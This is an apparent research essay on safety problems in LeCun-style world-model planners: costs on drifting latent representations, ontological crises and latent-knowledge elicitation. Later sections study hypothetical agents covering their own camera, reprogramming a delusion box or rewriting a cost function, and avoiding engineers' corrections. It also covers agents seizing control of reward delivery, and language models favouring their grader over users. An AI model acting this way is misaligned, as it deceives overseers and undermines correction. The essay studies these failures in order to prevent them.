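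Order and sign are what changed in the stove example, so even after this repair, someone has to look at labelled scenes to find out which coordinate represents hazard and whether a high value means danger. Designers can therefore write the intrinsic cost for an encoder trained this way only after training, whereas LeCun's definition suggests they could write it in advance.

### Costs defined by a picture of the goal

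Existing planners of LeCun's type mostly sidestep the difficulty by using distance. The user supplies an image of the desired result, the encoder turns it into a latent representation, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome lies close to it. In *LeWorldModel* the cost is the squared distance at the end of the plan:

C = ‖s[T] − Enc(x_goal)‖²

DINO-WM, an earlier system by Gaoyue Zhou, LeCun and others, uses the same kind of cost over the features of DINOv2, Meta's pretrained image network. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* and *Delta-JEPA*, both from 2026, report success rates on four simulated tasks: moving an agent through a door to a target (Two-Room), reaching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher), pushing a T-shaped block into place (Push-T), and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube). *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* includes a new test of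 the released LeWM model, and *Delta-JEPA* describes a successor to LeWM whose latent differences must reveal the action taken.

| System | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, published | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% |
| LeWM, published | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% |
| LeWM, released model tested again | 85.6% | 82.0% | 86.4% | 69.8% |
| Delta-JEPA, published | 100% | 81.3% | 89.1% | 79.3% |

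The scores depend noticeably on the evaluation. *Qantara* (2026) cites another independent test of the released LeWM, which found 89.3% on Push-T but only 68.0% on Reacher. The regularizer may explain LeWM's weak result on Two-Room, the simplest of the tasks. Maes and colleagues suggest that an encoder struggles to spread such a simple world evenly over a high-dimensional space, which may leave the representation poorly structured.

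V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-arm version of Meta's video model (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025), minimizes the sum of absolute differences between the predicted and goal representations. Its developers ran ten trials per task in each of two laboratories. The arm reached the target position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, a model trained by imitation, picked up and placed the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%. For picking and placing, the developers supplied three images, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, so people had already broken the task into steps.

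In one reaching task, the cost was lowest for a movement about half as long as the correct one. The robot replanned after every action and still ended within 4 cm of its targets, so frequent correction can make up for an inaccurate cost when each step is small and reversible.

In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether distance in the latent space corresponds to distance in the task. They took pairs of images and compared the gap between their latent representations with the gap between the true positions and angles of the objects. A correlation of 1 would mean that both gaps rank the pairs identically. The correlation for LeWM was 0.13 on Push-T and 0.00 on Cube, compared with 0.70 and 0.46 for DINO-WM. Separate networks could still recover most of the true state accurately from LeWM's latents, so the latents contained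 the information, but it had little influence on the distance between them.

This can happen because a fixed distance counts every coordinate equally, whereas a trained readout can pick out the relevant ones and ignore the rest. LeWM's representation has 192 coordinates. If all had the same spread and a block's position occupied two of them, the position would contribute on average about 1% of the squared distance between two scenes. LeWM still solves around 70% of Cube problems, so a correlation over random pairs evidently does not capture everything that guides the planner.

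Hu and colleagues added a training term that makes latent distances follow distances in the true state. With one of their two search methods, success rose by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points on five tasks. Training the encoder only to make the state easy to read from the representation helped less consistently. A guardrail that uses latent distance would have the same weakness, since a person's hand could be perfectly readable in the representation and still barely change the cost.

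Other groups replace the distance with a learned one. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) trains a network to estimate how far apart two states are in time and uses it as the planning cost on Two-Room and Reacher. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) trains the encoder so that latent distance approximates the remaining cost of reaching the goal, the quantity a critic estimates. Both report better planning, and both move more of the objective out of fixed code and into training.

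A goal image doesn't specify how the robot should reach the goal. *RoboJEPA* (2026), which tests latent planning on real arms, counts picking and placing as successful if the object ends up in the right position, no matter how often the robot dropped it on the way. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a cost that looks only at the final image would also ignore drops when the object is a glass of water. The image also contains details the user doesn't care about. If she took it in sunlight, some of the distance to the goal may reflect differences in lighting. LeCun's guardrails are meant to score every state along the way, but neither LeWM's cost nor V-JEPA 2-AC's contains such a term.

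### What the encoder leaves out

A cost can use only what the encoder has kept. If two scenes x₁ and x₂ get the same representation, then

IC(Enc(x₁)) = IC(Enc(x₂))

for every possible function IC. When one scene is dangerous and the other is not, no formula can penalize one without penalizing the other.

LeCun wants encoders to discard details such as the flutter of every leaf, because predicting them would waste the model's capacity. But training favors what is predictable, and a danger can be hard to predict. If a faulty socket in a workshop sparks at random, the world model cannot predict the sparks, so an encoder can lower the prediction error by omitting them. It may still record them, because SIGReg requires variety in the representations and the encoder may fill spare coordinates with unpredictable details. A danger that unfolds regularly, such as a spreading fire, is useful for prediction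 once it has begun. A guardrail against fire might therefore work even where a guardrail against sparks fails because the encoder has omitted them.

In a simulated world with eight variables, Klindt and colleagues tested representations with fewer than eight coordinates. The encoder preserved some variables, or combinations of them, almost intact and lost the others, rather than keeping a blurred version of everything. They do not establish what determines which ones it keeps. SIGReg is a weak safeguard against such losses. Das and Chaudhari constructed batches of 64-number vectors that varied along only 48 directions, and SIGReg's statistical test accepted every batch as evenly spread.

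*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a related failure, "physical representation laziness", in which the encoder does not collapse but omits physical facts that planning requires. The paper proposes also training the encoder with physical measurements, which improved both prediction and planning. When designers have explicit physical rules, the extra readout can also help the planner follow them, making it close to a working guardrail.

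Sometimes the information never reaches the encoder. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) compares a planner whose representation includes what it has learned about touch with one built on V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Meta's video model. In a grasping and lifting task, the planner with touch succeeded in 43 of 50 scenes and the V-JEPA 2.1 planner in 27. In one scene, the V-JEPA 2.1 planner squeezed the object with a peak force of 8.9 newtons, above the limit of 8, and still failed to lift it high enough. LeCun's pain term depends on force, and a representation made from video alone gives a planner little information for predicting it.

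### When the agent's concepts change

A rotation is a mild change to an encoder because it keeps all the old information, and reversing it restores the old cost. Peter de Blanc studied harder cases in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is the set of states and objects an agent uses to model the world. If the agent's goal refers to those objects and the agent replaces its model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined.

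Suppose a robot's first world model has a single variable for whether a room is occupied, and its value is high whenever something warm moves there. A fixed cost forbids driving fast in an occupied room. After a year of learning, the model distinguishes people, dogs and fan heaters, and nothing in it corresponds to "occupied" any more. The fixed cost does not determine whether dogs count as occupants.

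De Blanc looked for a general procedure to translate the goal. One method finds the probabilistic matching between old and new states under which the two models' predictions agree best, then uses it to assign the old values to the new states. In the robot's case, this would probably map all three categories back to "occupied". That is safe but inconvenient, since a fan heater would still count as "occupied". The method also preserves the old model's mistakes. If the first model had classified a motionless person as furniture, the translated cost could do so too, even though the new model distinguishes the two.

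In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that what people value is a function of variables in their own models of the world. A mother who wants her son to be happy cares about something she never observes directly but infers from phone calls and visits. To make his happiness a cost, designers must find the variable that stands for it in the agent's representation. The agent may have no such variable and still predict everything it needs to. It might instead represent combinations of his tone of voice, sleep and spending that match no human word.

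In the discussion of his critique, Byrnes raised a similar problem about labels. A reader had objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes latent variables as its input, whereas Byrnes's imagined judge of human happiness looked at video frames. Byrnes agreed that using latents might make the judge generalize better, but he thought it could make labelling much harder, because the latents partly reflect how the agent is thinking about a scene. For example, if someone feels physically well but is in mental distress, the label should depend on which of these the agent is attending to, and a person looking at the latents as a list of numbers cannot tell which it is.

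Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center turned this into a technical challenge in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Its internal state may encode that the diamond is gone, even if the camera image looks normal. The challenge is to train a second network, the reporter, to use that internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" truthfully.

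People supply the training answers based on what they can see. Two reporters fit these answers perfectly: one that translates the AI's knowledge into human terms, and one that predicts what a person watching the video would say. They disagree only in cases where the person would be wrong, and the training data lacks correct labels for those cases. Christiano and his colleagues went through a series of training methods and found a possible counterexample to each. Their argument shows that a perfect score on labelled data can't be used to tell the two reporters apart. It doesn't show that ordinary training usually yields the wrong one, because they deliberately looked for worst cases. The same problem applies to a guardrail that reads hazard from latents, since it is a reporter that answers a single question.

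### Four repairs

The most direct repair is to freeze the encoder, as DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC do. The world model then has to match fixed targets, so a rotated world model would have a higher loss and the ambiguity disappears. This fully answers the rotation argument, but it has two drawbacks. The agent keeps whatever gaps its encoder had when it was frozen, which may be acceptable for a machine that packs the same boxes every day, but less so for the continually learning agent LeCun has in mind. Engineers also still have to find how the frozen representation encodes hazard, which means training a recognizer on labelled scenes and freezing that too. As with Byrnes's frozen judge of happiness, stability does not make the result correct. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions went wrong for some camera positions even though its encoder never changed, and the developers moved the camera by hand until they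 found a position that worked.

Roman Leventov, who writes on AI alignment, is the reader mentioned earlier who would treat an immutable module as a very slow learner. In his reply to Byrnes, he also proposes slowing down the world model so that the critic, the tools for interpreting the agent and people's understanding of it can keep up.

Slow change protects a fixed cost only if developers use the extra time for checks, such as running a set of known dangerous scenes through the agent after every update and comparing their costs with the original ones. Leventov's emphasis on tracking suggests that he would agree. If the encoder in the stove example turns by one degree per update, the first update lowers the cost of the stove scene from 0.400 to 0.396, which nobody would notice, but after 45 updates the cost is zero. Slow change also keeps the agent's broad concepts years out of date, which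 a developer under competitive pressure might not accept.

Leventov also recalled an idea, which he thought might have come from LeCun's paper, of training separate networks to turn the world model's states into readable text that people or other programs could judge. This would help with the labelling problem, and the text would keep its meaning when the latent space rotates, provided that engineers retrain the translator. He did not know how to start such training alongside the critic, though he expected engineers to manage it. However, the translator is a reporter in the sense of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, with the same two ways of fitting its training data. It also cannot describe what the representation lacks. When Maes and colleagues trained a decoder to turn LeWM's imagined states back into pictures, it reproduced the general scene well but not details such as the angle of the robot's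 gripper.

The most practical option is to refit the readout whenever the encoder changes. In the stove example, hazard was originally the first coordinate, so the readout was w = (1, 0) and the cost was max(0, w·s − 0.5). After the rotation, a fit to the same labelled scenes gives w = (0, 1), and the stove scene again has a readout of 0.9 and a cost of 0.4. If the change is purely a rotation, engineers don't need labels. They can run the old and new encoders on the same stored images, calculate the rotation that best maps one set of outputs to the other, and apply it to the cost. *Social-JEPA* proposes this kind of linear alignment for models trained separately.

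There is good evidence that refitting can work for simple physical quantities. In Push-T, linear readouts of LeWM's latents correlated at 0.99 with the block's true position and 0.90 with its angle. Designers can also align latents with measured physical states during training, as *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) does. For quantities that no instrument measures, such as distress, the fit can be no better than the labels. Any readout may also fail on unfamiliar scenes, as Byrnes's judge of happiness could.

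With refitting, the function inside the cost is trained, contrary to the letter of LeCun's rule. "Hardwired" can then describe only the collection of labelled scenes and the procedure for learning from them, which stay fixed. That can still matter for safety, because people can inspect the scenes, add to them and keep the agent's own learning from altering them. But the guardrail becomes a supervised classifier, with the strengths and weaknesses of one, so LeCun's contrast between fixed guardrails and fine-tuned behaviour is less sharp.

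Some guardrails can bypass the learned representation. V-JEPA 2-AC describes each action as a change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening, in coordinates measured from the robot's base. A planner can therefore estimate where the gripper will be by adding the planned movements to its present position, without using the encoder. A fixed cost on entering a marked zone would keep its meaning however much the model is retrained. The developers already impose one limit of this type, a maximum movement of about 13 cm per action, though they do so to keep the world model accurate. A fixed zone cost can protect a shelf of glassware whose location the engineers have measured, but not a child who is about to walk into the robot's path, because the child's future position is predicted only in the latent representation.

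## Incentives to manipulate the perceptions from which costs are computed

A fixed cost can stop tracking danger by accident, as when engineers retrain an encoder. The agent's own actions can also cause this, and a planner may choose them because they lower the computed cost. Tampering means lowering the computed cost by changing the cost function or its inputs instead of the situation the cost should measure.

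### Covering the camera

Suppose a household robot finds a smouldering cushion. A guardrail adds 10 to the cost for a fire hazard. Carrying the cushion outside adds 3 for effort, while hanging a cloth over the robot's own camera adds 1. The best plan depends on whether the guardrail scores the state of the room or the camera's view of it.

| Plan | Total cost if the guardrail scores the predicted camera image | Total cost if it scores the predicted state of the room |
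|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Remove the cushion | 3 | 3 |
| Cover the camera | 1 | 11 |

The robot covers its camera with a cloth under the image-based cost and removes the cushion under the state-based cost. Its predictions are correct in both cases, so a better world model would not help under the image-based cost. It would only let the robot predict more reliably that covering the camera lowers the cost.

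LeCun's intrinsic cost is computed from a state, which protects against manipulated perceptions only if the state represents the fire separately from how the fire looks. The joint-embedding training he prefers does not ensure this. It trains the world model to predict the encoder's representation of the next image, which is black once the cloth covers the camera. If the encoder works on one image at a time, a black image has the same representation whether or not the cushion is smouldering. Even a world model that has learned its task perfectly will predict that representation, so the guardrail cannot detect the fire from it.

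In LeCun's paper, the world model also estimates what the sensors miss and has access to a short-term memory. Such a model could keep track of the fire while the camera's view is blocked. Training will favour this only if it improves prediction, for example because robots sometimes took the cloth off again and recorded flames. If the training recordings never show a hidden hazard reappearing, treating hidden hazards as gone doesn't increase the model's prediction error in training.

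### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, put the problem in a general form. They imagined a device, the delusion box, that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can program it with any function d, and then receives

o = d(oₑ)

where oₑ is what the world would have shown it. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would reprogram it. Their agents are idealizations modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and therefore cannot run on a real computer.

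A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can set the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is then worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward in worlds without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

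P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work needs to be 67% sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be 91% sure. The threshold rises with what the agent expects from honest work, but only an agent that already gets the maximum has nothing to gain from the box.

An agent with a goal defined by its observations also uses the box if faking those observations is sufficiently quicker than obtaining them genuinely. An agent that tries to predict its inputs uses it too, because it can program the box to produce a monotonous, easily predicted sequence. An agent that seeks knowledge, by contrast, will not keep using the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from a program it wrote itself.

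Today's planners of LeCun's type resemble the agent whose goal is a set of observations. When the cost is the distance between the predicted representation and the representation of a goal picture, a robot can bring the cost close to zero by holding a print of the picture in front of its camera. The curiosity drive on LeCun's list is closer to the knowledge seeker's goal and might discourage a robot from blinding itself, but the robot could still cover one sensor and satisfy its curiosity with the others.

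An agent that uses the box may still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also considered worlds that can alter the agent's code. They argued that, under reasonable conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent then behaves like one whose only task is to survive. Its reward is fixed at the maximum and can fall only if the agent loses the code that keeps it there.

### Scoring the modelled world

As a remedy, Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility, which is cost with the sign reversed, from the agent's learned model of its environment instead of from its observations. In the cushion example, this corresponds to the state-based cost. He thinks the method should work for agents that act in the physical world, though he does not expect it to work in every conceivable environment.

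Hibbard drew on how people avoid self-delusion. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he observes that watching a film updates his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the real one. Learned values may also help people resist self-delusion, but his proposal relies on the model. The agent therefore needs an accurate model, as he acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He adds that an inaccurate model would cause much simpler disasters anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

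A cost over states can still reward delusion if the state includes the delusion itself. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a utility function that takes a complete state as input and is highest when a delusion clamps the reward to 1. The function must depend only on the part of the state that the delusion leaves unchanged to exclude such cases. Hibbard replied privately that his model-based functions were different in spirit.

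A hazard readout fitted to learned representations has the same ambiguity as the reporter in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. It can track the smouldering cushion or the smoke in the camera image, which nearly always agree in ordinary recordings. Engineers can separate the two by adding scenes with covered or misdirected cameras and labelling them according to whether the hazard is really present. This works only if the representation contains information about the hazard in those scenes, and it cannot cover deceptions the engineers did not think of.

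### Tampering with the cost function and with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to study these incentives. The diagrams show the agent's decisions as squares, its reward as diamonds and everything else as circles, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a chain shows that the incentive is possible, but not that the agent has it. In the cushion example, one chain runs from the action to the room to the cost, and another runs from the action to the cloth to the image to the cost.

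"Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. Tampering with the function includes rewriting the code that computes the reward, or corrupting the feedback that people use to correct it. The paper illustrates this with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds but mistakenly installed a function that rewards rocks. The agent can visit the user to have the function corrected, or step on either of two special tiles to change the value of rocks or diamonds. An ordinary reward maximizer makes both valuable and collects everything.

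The remedy, which Everitt and his co-authors trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to score imagined futures with the function the agent has now. If Cₜ is the cost function in force at time t, an ordinary agent minimizes the first of these sums and the repaired agent minimizes the second:

C₁(s[1]) + C₂(s[2]) + … + C_T(s[T])

C₀(s[1]) + C₀(s[2]) + … + C₀(s[T])

A plan to overwrite the cost function with zeros gains nothing under the second sum, because C₀ still scores the states that follow. LeCun's planner already works this way, which gives his design an advantage here over agents that maximize an external signal.

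The repaired agent may still have an incentive to protect its present function. In the grid world, it avoids the user and collects rocks if it foresees that a changed function will govern its later actions. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent lacks this incentive if it plans as though its present function will govern all its later actions, even though that may be false. This agent doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it gathers diamonds.

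LeCun's planner resembles the version that accepts correction, since it chooses a whole sequence of actions by scoring it with the present cost. But the critic could make the planner avoid correction, because it learns from the costs that actually followed each state, including any that rose because engineers had made the cost stricter. It may then predict a high future cost for meeting an engineer, and the planner would avoid the meeting. Everitt and his co-authors mention a similar difference among learning algorithms. Those that learn from the actions an agent actually took may account for future changes to its goals, while those that learn from the best available action may ignore them.

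The results also assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the function's code, an agent might gain by rewriting that code to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

Everitt and his co-authors analyse ways to learn a reward function from ongoing human corrections without letting the agent steer the learning. One design treats all feedback as evidence about what the user wants. Another uses the reward function that would have been learned if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Under their assumptions, neither design gives the agent an incentive to corrupt the feedback. Both may still give it an incentive to get more feedback, and it could even interrogate the user by force. LeCun's intrinsic cost does not learn, so these designs matter for it only if engineers keep refitting a guardrail to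 new human labels.

An agent that tampers with its inputs leaves the reward function intact but feeds it false information. In another version of the grid world, the agent can see only a few squares and can in effect tape small pictures of diamonds to its lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then looking at the goal area. In the flipped Lego brick example, by contrast, the simulator gave the true height, but the formula rewarded the wrong thing.

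Everitt and his co-authors discuss two remedies. One is a reward based on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, which could be given only for the exact steps that complete the task as intended. But anyone able to write such a reward could program the steps directly. The more useful remedy is Hibbard's, which they describe as a reward based on the agent's beliefs. They point out that a fixed reward over beliefs, like a fixed cost over LeCun's latent representations, can change its meaning when the agent's model changes. An agent that takes this into account may try to keep its world model from changing. It loses that incentive if it plans as though its present model will govern all its later actions.

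The remedy works only if the agent's beliefs represent the hazard and the cost function interprets those beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets. Training will encourage the agent to represent the hazard only if some observations reveal it. In the grid world, the agent sees the real diamonds before it tapes anything to its lens, and it can clear the lens later. LeCun's agent would need similar experience and a reliable readout of its latents. His architecture therefore removes most of the incentive to rewrite the cost, but the incentive to distort the cost's inputs depends on what the encoder and world model have learned.

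Using the same camera for planning and for computing the cost gives some protection, because an agent that covers the lens loses information for planning. A separate guardrail sensor, such as a laser scanner around a robot arm, lacks this protection because covering it leaves the planner's view intact. Designers can compensate by treating every blocked or missing reading as danger. If the cushion guardrail also added 10 to the cost for a black image, covering the camera would cost 11 and removing the cushion would again be the better plan. To fool the guardrail, the robot would then have to fake an image of a safe room, which is harder than covering the lens.

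### When an agent must infer what its reward means

Many reinforcement-learning agents, unlike LeCun's, must infer from experience what produces their reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that this inference can go wrong in a way no evidence corrects. Suppose a supervisor watches a robot tidy a room and types a score. The robot can suppose that its reward depends on how tidy the room is, or that it depends on the number it receives. Every past score fits both ideas. If the robot ever types a high score itself, the second idea will still predict the reward it gets.

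An agent whose goal is the number it receives has a reason to take control of how that number is delivered, and then to keep people from taking that control back. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

That conclusion needs strong assumptions. The agent must be good at forming hypotheses about the source of its reward, must not start with a strong bias towards the intended one, and must be able to test easily which is right. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* discusses two others. The agent must have a rich choice of actions, which internet access could provide, and it must be likely to beat weaker opponents in any game it can win at all. A robot arm in a cage does not have a rich choice of actions. It is harder to judge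 whether an agent starts with a strong bias towards the intended hypothesis, because that depends on what its network learned before it received any reward.

Critics also doubt that a trained agent will aim at reward at all. Cohen discusses this objection in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Reward changes a network during training, but the network need not represent reward. *Physics of RL*, an online essay that models such training mathematically, points out that an agent could, in the extreme case, memorize a table of good actions for every training environment.

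This objection is much weaker against LeCun's design, because engineers program his planner to search for low computed cost whatever its networks have learned. But his critic faces an ambiguity like the one Cohen and his co-authors describe. It learns which states precede low recorded costs, and both an extinguished fire and a covered camera may precede them.

Cohen and colleagues review several ways to avoid the problem and have concerns about each. One is myopia, making an agent optimize only for the near future. A planner with a short horizon is partly myopic, so it has little time to deceive a supervisor. But hanging up a cloth takes only seconds, and LeCun's critic is designed to make the agent account for outcomes beyond the horizon.

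### Cost gradients into perception

An agent can also come to perceive less danger without tampering with its sensors. LeCun writes that the gradient of the cost, which measures how each module's output affects the cost, can flow back through the world model, the actor and perception "for planning, reasoning, and learning". Planning uses the gradient to change only the proposed actions, while learning uses it to change a network's weights. If learning changes the perception encoder's weights to lower the cost, it rewards the encoder for missing hazards.

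Suppose the encoder turns the brightness of a smouldering cushion's glow, x = 0.9, into a hazard reading h = w·x, with w = 1, and the guardrail cost is 10h = 9. The cost changes by 10x = 9 per unit change in w, so a training step of size 0.05 lowers w to 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.55 and the cost to 4.95. A second step lowers w to 0.1 and the cost to 0.9. The cost has fallen even though the cushion is still smouldering, the guardrail's formula has not changed, and the agent has made no plan to deceive anyone.

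Other parts of the training may counteract this. SIGReg, the term that keeps latent representations evenly spread, would penalize shrinking a coordinate towards zero. It would not penalize a rotation, which was enough to bring the guardrail cost to zero in the earlier stove example. If scenes were spread perfectly evenly, a rotation would not lower the average guardrail cost, because it would raise the cost in some scenes as much as it lowered it in others. But an agent that spends most of its day near stoves would get its cost gradient mainly from stove scenes, so training could still favour a rotation that lowers the cost in those scenes.

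Engineers can block the gradient from the cost to the encoder by treating the encoder's output as a constant when they compute weight updates. The encoder then gets no signal to lower the cost, but the gradient can still reach the actions during planning. DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel don't use a task or guardrail cost to train their encoders. The problem would arise only in a fuller version of LeCun's design that used the cost to train perception.

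The drawback of blocking is that the encoder no longer learns from the cost which details matter. A thin wisp of smoke may barely affect prediction yet be very important for safety. A better training signal would reward accuracy, for instance by penalizing the squared difference between the hazard reading and a thermometer reading or human label. This would correct readings that are too low as strongly as readings that are too high. The target must come from outside the encoder. Training the encoder to reduce the critic's error would be unsafe, because the critic predicts intrinsic costs that the agent computes from the encoder's own output. The encoder could then make the critic's predictions perfect by making every scene look equally harmless.

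The gradient can also bias perception when it is used for "reasoning" rather than training. If perception settles an ambiguous image by choosing the interpretation with the lowest total energy, and that energy includes the intrinsic cost, it will tend to favor less costly interpretations, such as a sunset over a fire. This bias changes no weights, so a block that applies only during training would not prevent it. Engineers would also have to exclude the cost from perception's inferences.

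Even with both blocks, the planner influences what the encoder learns by choosing where the robot goes and what it looks at. A robot that turns away from fires will record few pictures of them, and later training may leave its encoder worse at recognizing them. Engineers can counter this by adding hazard scenes to the training data.

### Reward-seeking in language models

The most relevant recent experiments use language models, which lack LeCun's planner and cost module. They test whether training can make a network try to satisfy the process that scores it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader, the system that scores its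 answers, prefers one style of code while users or developers prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it learned its grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users' or developers'.

Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The difference stayed near zero when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. The late version's honesty also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded, including in a test where finishing a coding task required breaking a promise. As a check, the researchers measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat for reward. The difference was 86 percentage points for that version and 33 for the unmodified model.

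In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Reward-seeking is broader than tampering, since a model can write code in the style its grader scores highest without interfering with the grader.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why such traits spread. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it on several training pipelines and models. The simpler model in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because reasoning about the grader can help in every environment, while a trick for one environment helps only there.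 That model assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as specific skills do. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes how training can also amplify traits that the reward does not target, with an equation that closely matched the changes measured in language models.

In LeCun's architecture, these findings would apply most directly to a fast policy trained by reinforcement learning on many tasks. His planner favours low computed cost without such training because it is designed to search for actions that minimise that cost.

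## The trainable critic: how it learns and how much of a plan it decides

LeCun's planner minimizes the critic's forecast of intrinsic cost just as it minimizes any fixed term. An agent with a perfectly written intrinsic cost will therefore still choose bad plans if its critic forecasts that cost badly. How bad the plans are depends on what the critic has learned and how much of a plan's score comes from the critic.

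### From stored costs to a forecast

The critic trains on the agent's stored record of states and intrinsic costs. It retrieves an old state, s[τ], together with the cost recorded δ steps later, IC(s[τ+δ]), and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error

L = (IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ]))²

LeCun calls training the critic on a single delay, δ, a simple scenario. Suppose a robot passes through three harmless states on its way to a stove, touches the stove in the fourth, which costs 8, and then backs away. With δ = 1, the critic learns to predict 8 from the third state and 0 from the first two. With δ = 2, it predicts 8 from the second state and 0 from the third, just before the burn. A critic trained this way misses costs that arrive sooner or later than δ.

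LeCun mentions a more complex scheme, in which the critic predicts a discounted sum of all future costs:

TC(s[t]) ≈ IC(s[t+1]) + g·IC(s[t+2]) + g²·IC(s[t+3]) + …

The discount g, a number slightly below 1, makes later costs count for less. At g = 0.9, the correct forecasts for the three states before the burn are 6.48, 7.2 and 8.

A robot that never stops working never observes the whole sum. Reinforcement learning usually solves this with a bootstrapped target, also called a temporal-difference target, which takes one observed cost and lets the critic's own estimate stand in for the rest:

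y = IC(s[t+1]) + g·TC(s[t+1])

Suppose all the estimates start at 0, and each update moves an estimate all the way to its target. The first pass through the memory changes only the third state's estimate, to 8. The next pass raises the second state's estimate to 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the one after that raises the first state's to 6.48. The predicted cost spreads back one state per pass, and errors spread the same way. If the critic wrongly estimates 2 for the third state, training pulls the second state's estimate towards 1.8, even though the memory holds the correct cost of the burn.

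Practical systems limit this problem in several ways. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned these games without knowing their rules. For Atari games, its target adds several observed rewards to an estimate of later ones. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a planner for simulated robots trained with five critics. Its target uses the lower of two randomly chosen reward estimates from slowly changing copies of these critics. An agent that minimizes cost would instead use the higher of two cost estimates as a precaution against optimism.

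The critic in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, leans the other way. It learns the number of steps to a goal from recordings of random movement. Since random movement is a poor guide to what a good planner could achieve, one version penalizes overestimating the cost four times as heavily as underestimating it. This pushes the estimate towards the best outcomes in the recordings, whether they came from skill or luck. If a door jams half the time, so that a trip takes either 5 steps or 15, the average is 10 but this critic estimates 7. The paper acknowledges that the method is biased in random environments. If the cost represented injury, the same bias would make a gamble look safer than it is.

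### Why a short plan needs a forecast at its end

Suppose a robot plans five steps ahead, its battery will last 20 steps, and the charger is eight steps away. Driving to the charger takes effort now, and the robot's plans all end before the battery runs out, so it keeps working. After 15 steps, its plans extend far enough to include the flat battery, but the robot no longer has enough charge to reach the charger. Replanning at every step does not help, because each plan is correct for the five steps it covers.

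Hansen and colleagues make the general point that a planner with a finite horizon finds actions that are only locally optimal in time. Their remedy is to add a learned estimate at the end of the plan. With a horizon of H steps, and written as a cost, the score becomes

F = IC(s[1]) + g·IC(s[2]) + … + g^(H−1)·IC(s[H]) + g^H·TC(s[H])

A critic that has learned what happens when the battery runs low will raise the cost of any plan that leaves the robot too far from the charger. One pass through the critic's network replaces many steps of simulation, and LeCun gives this saving in computation as one of the critic's two purposes. The other is to let the configurator direct the agent towards subgoals. He also suggests that a critic submodule could hold an objective inferred from watching experts, in which case it would not forecast the intrinsic cost.

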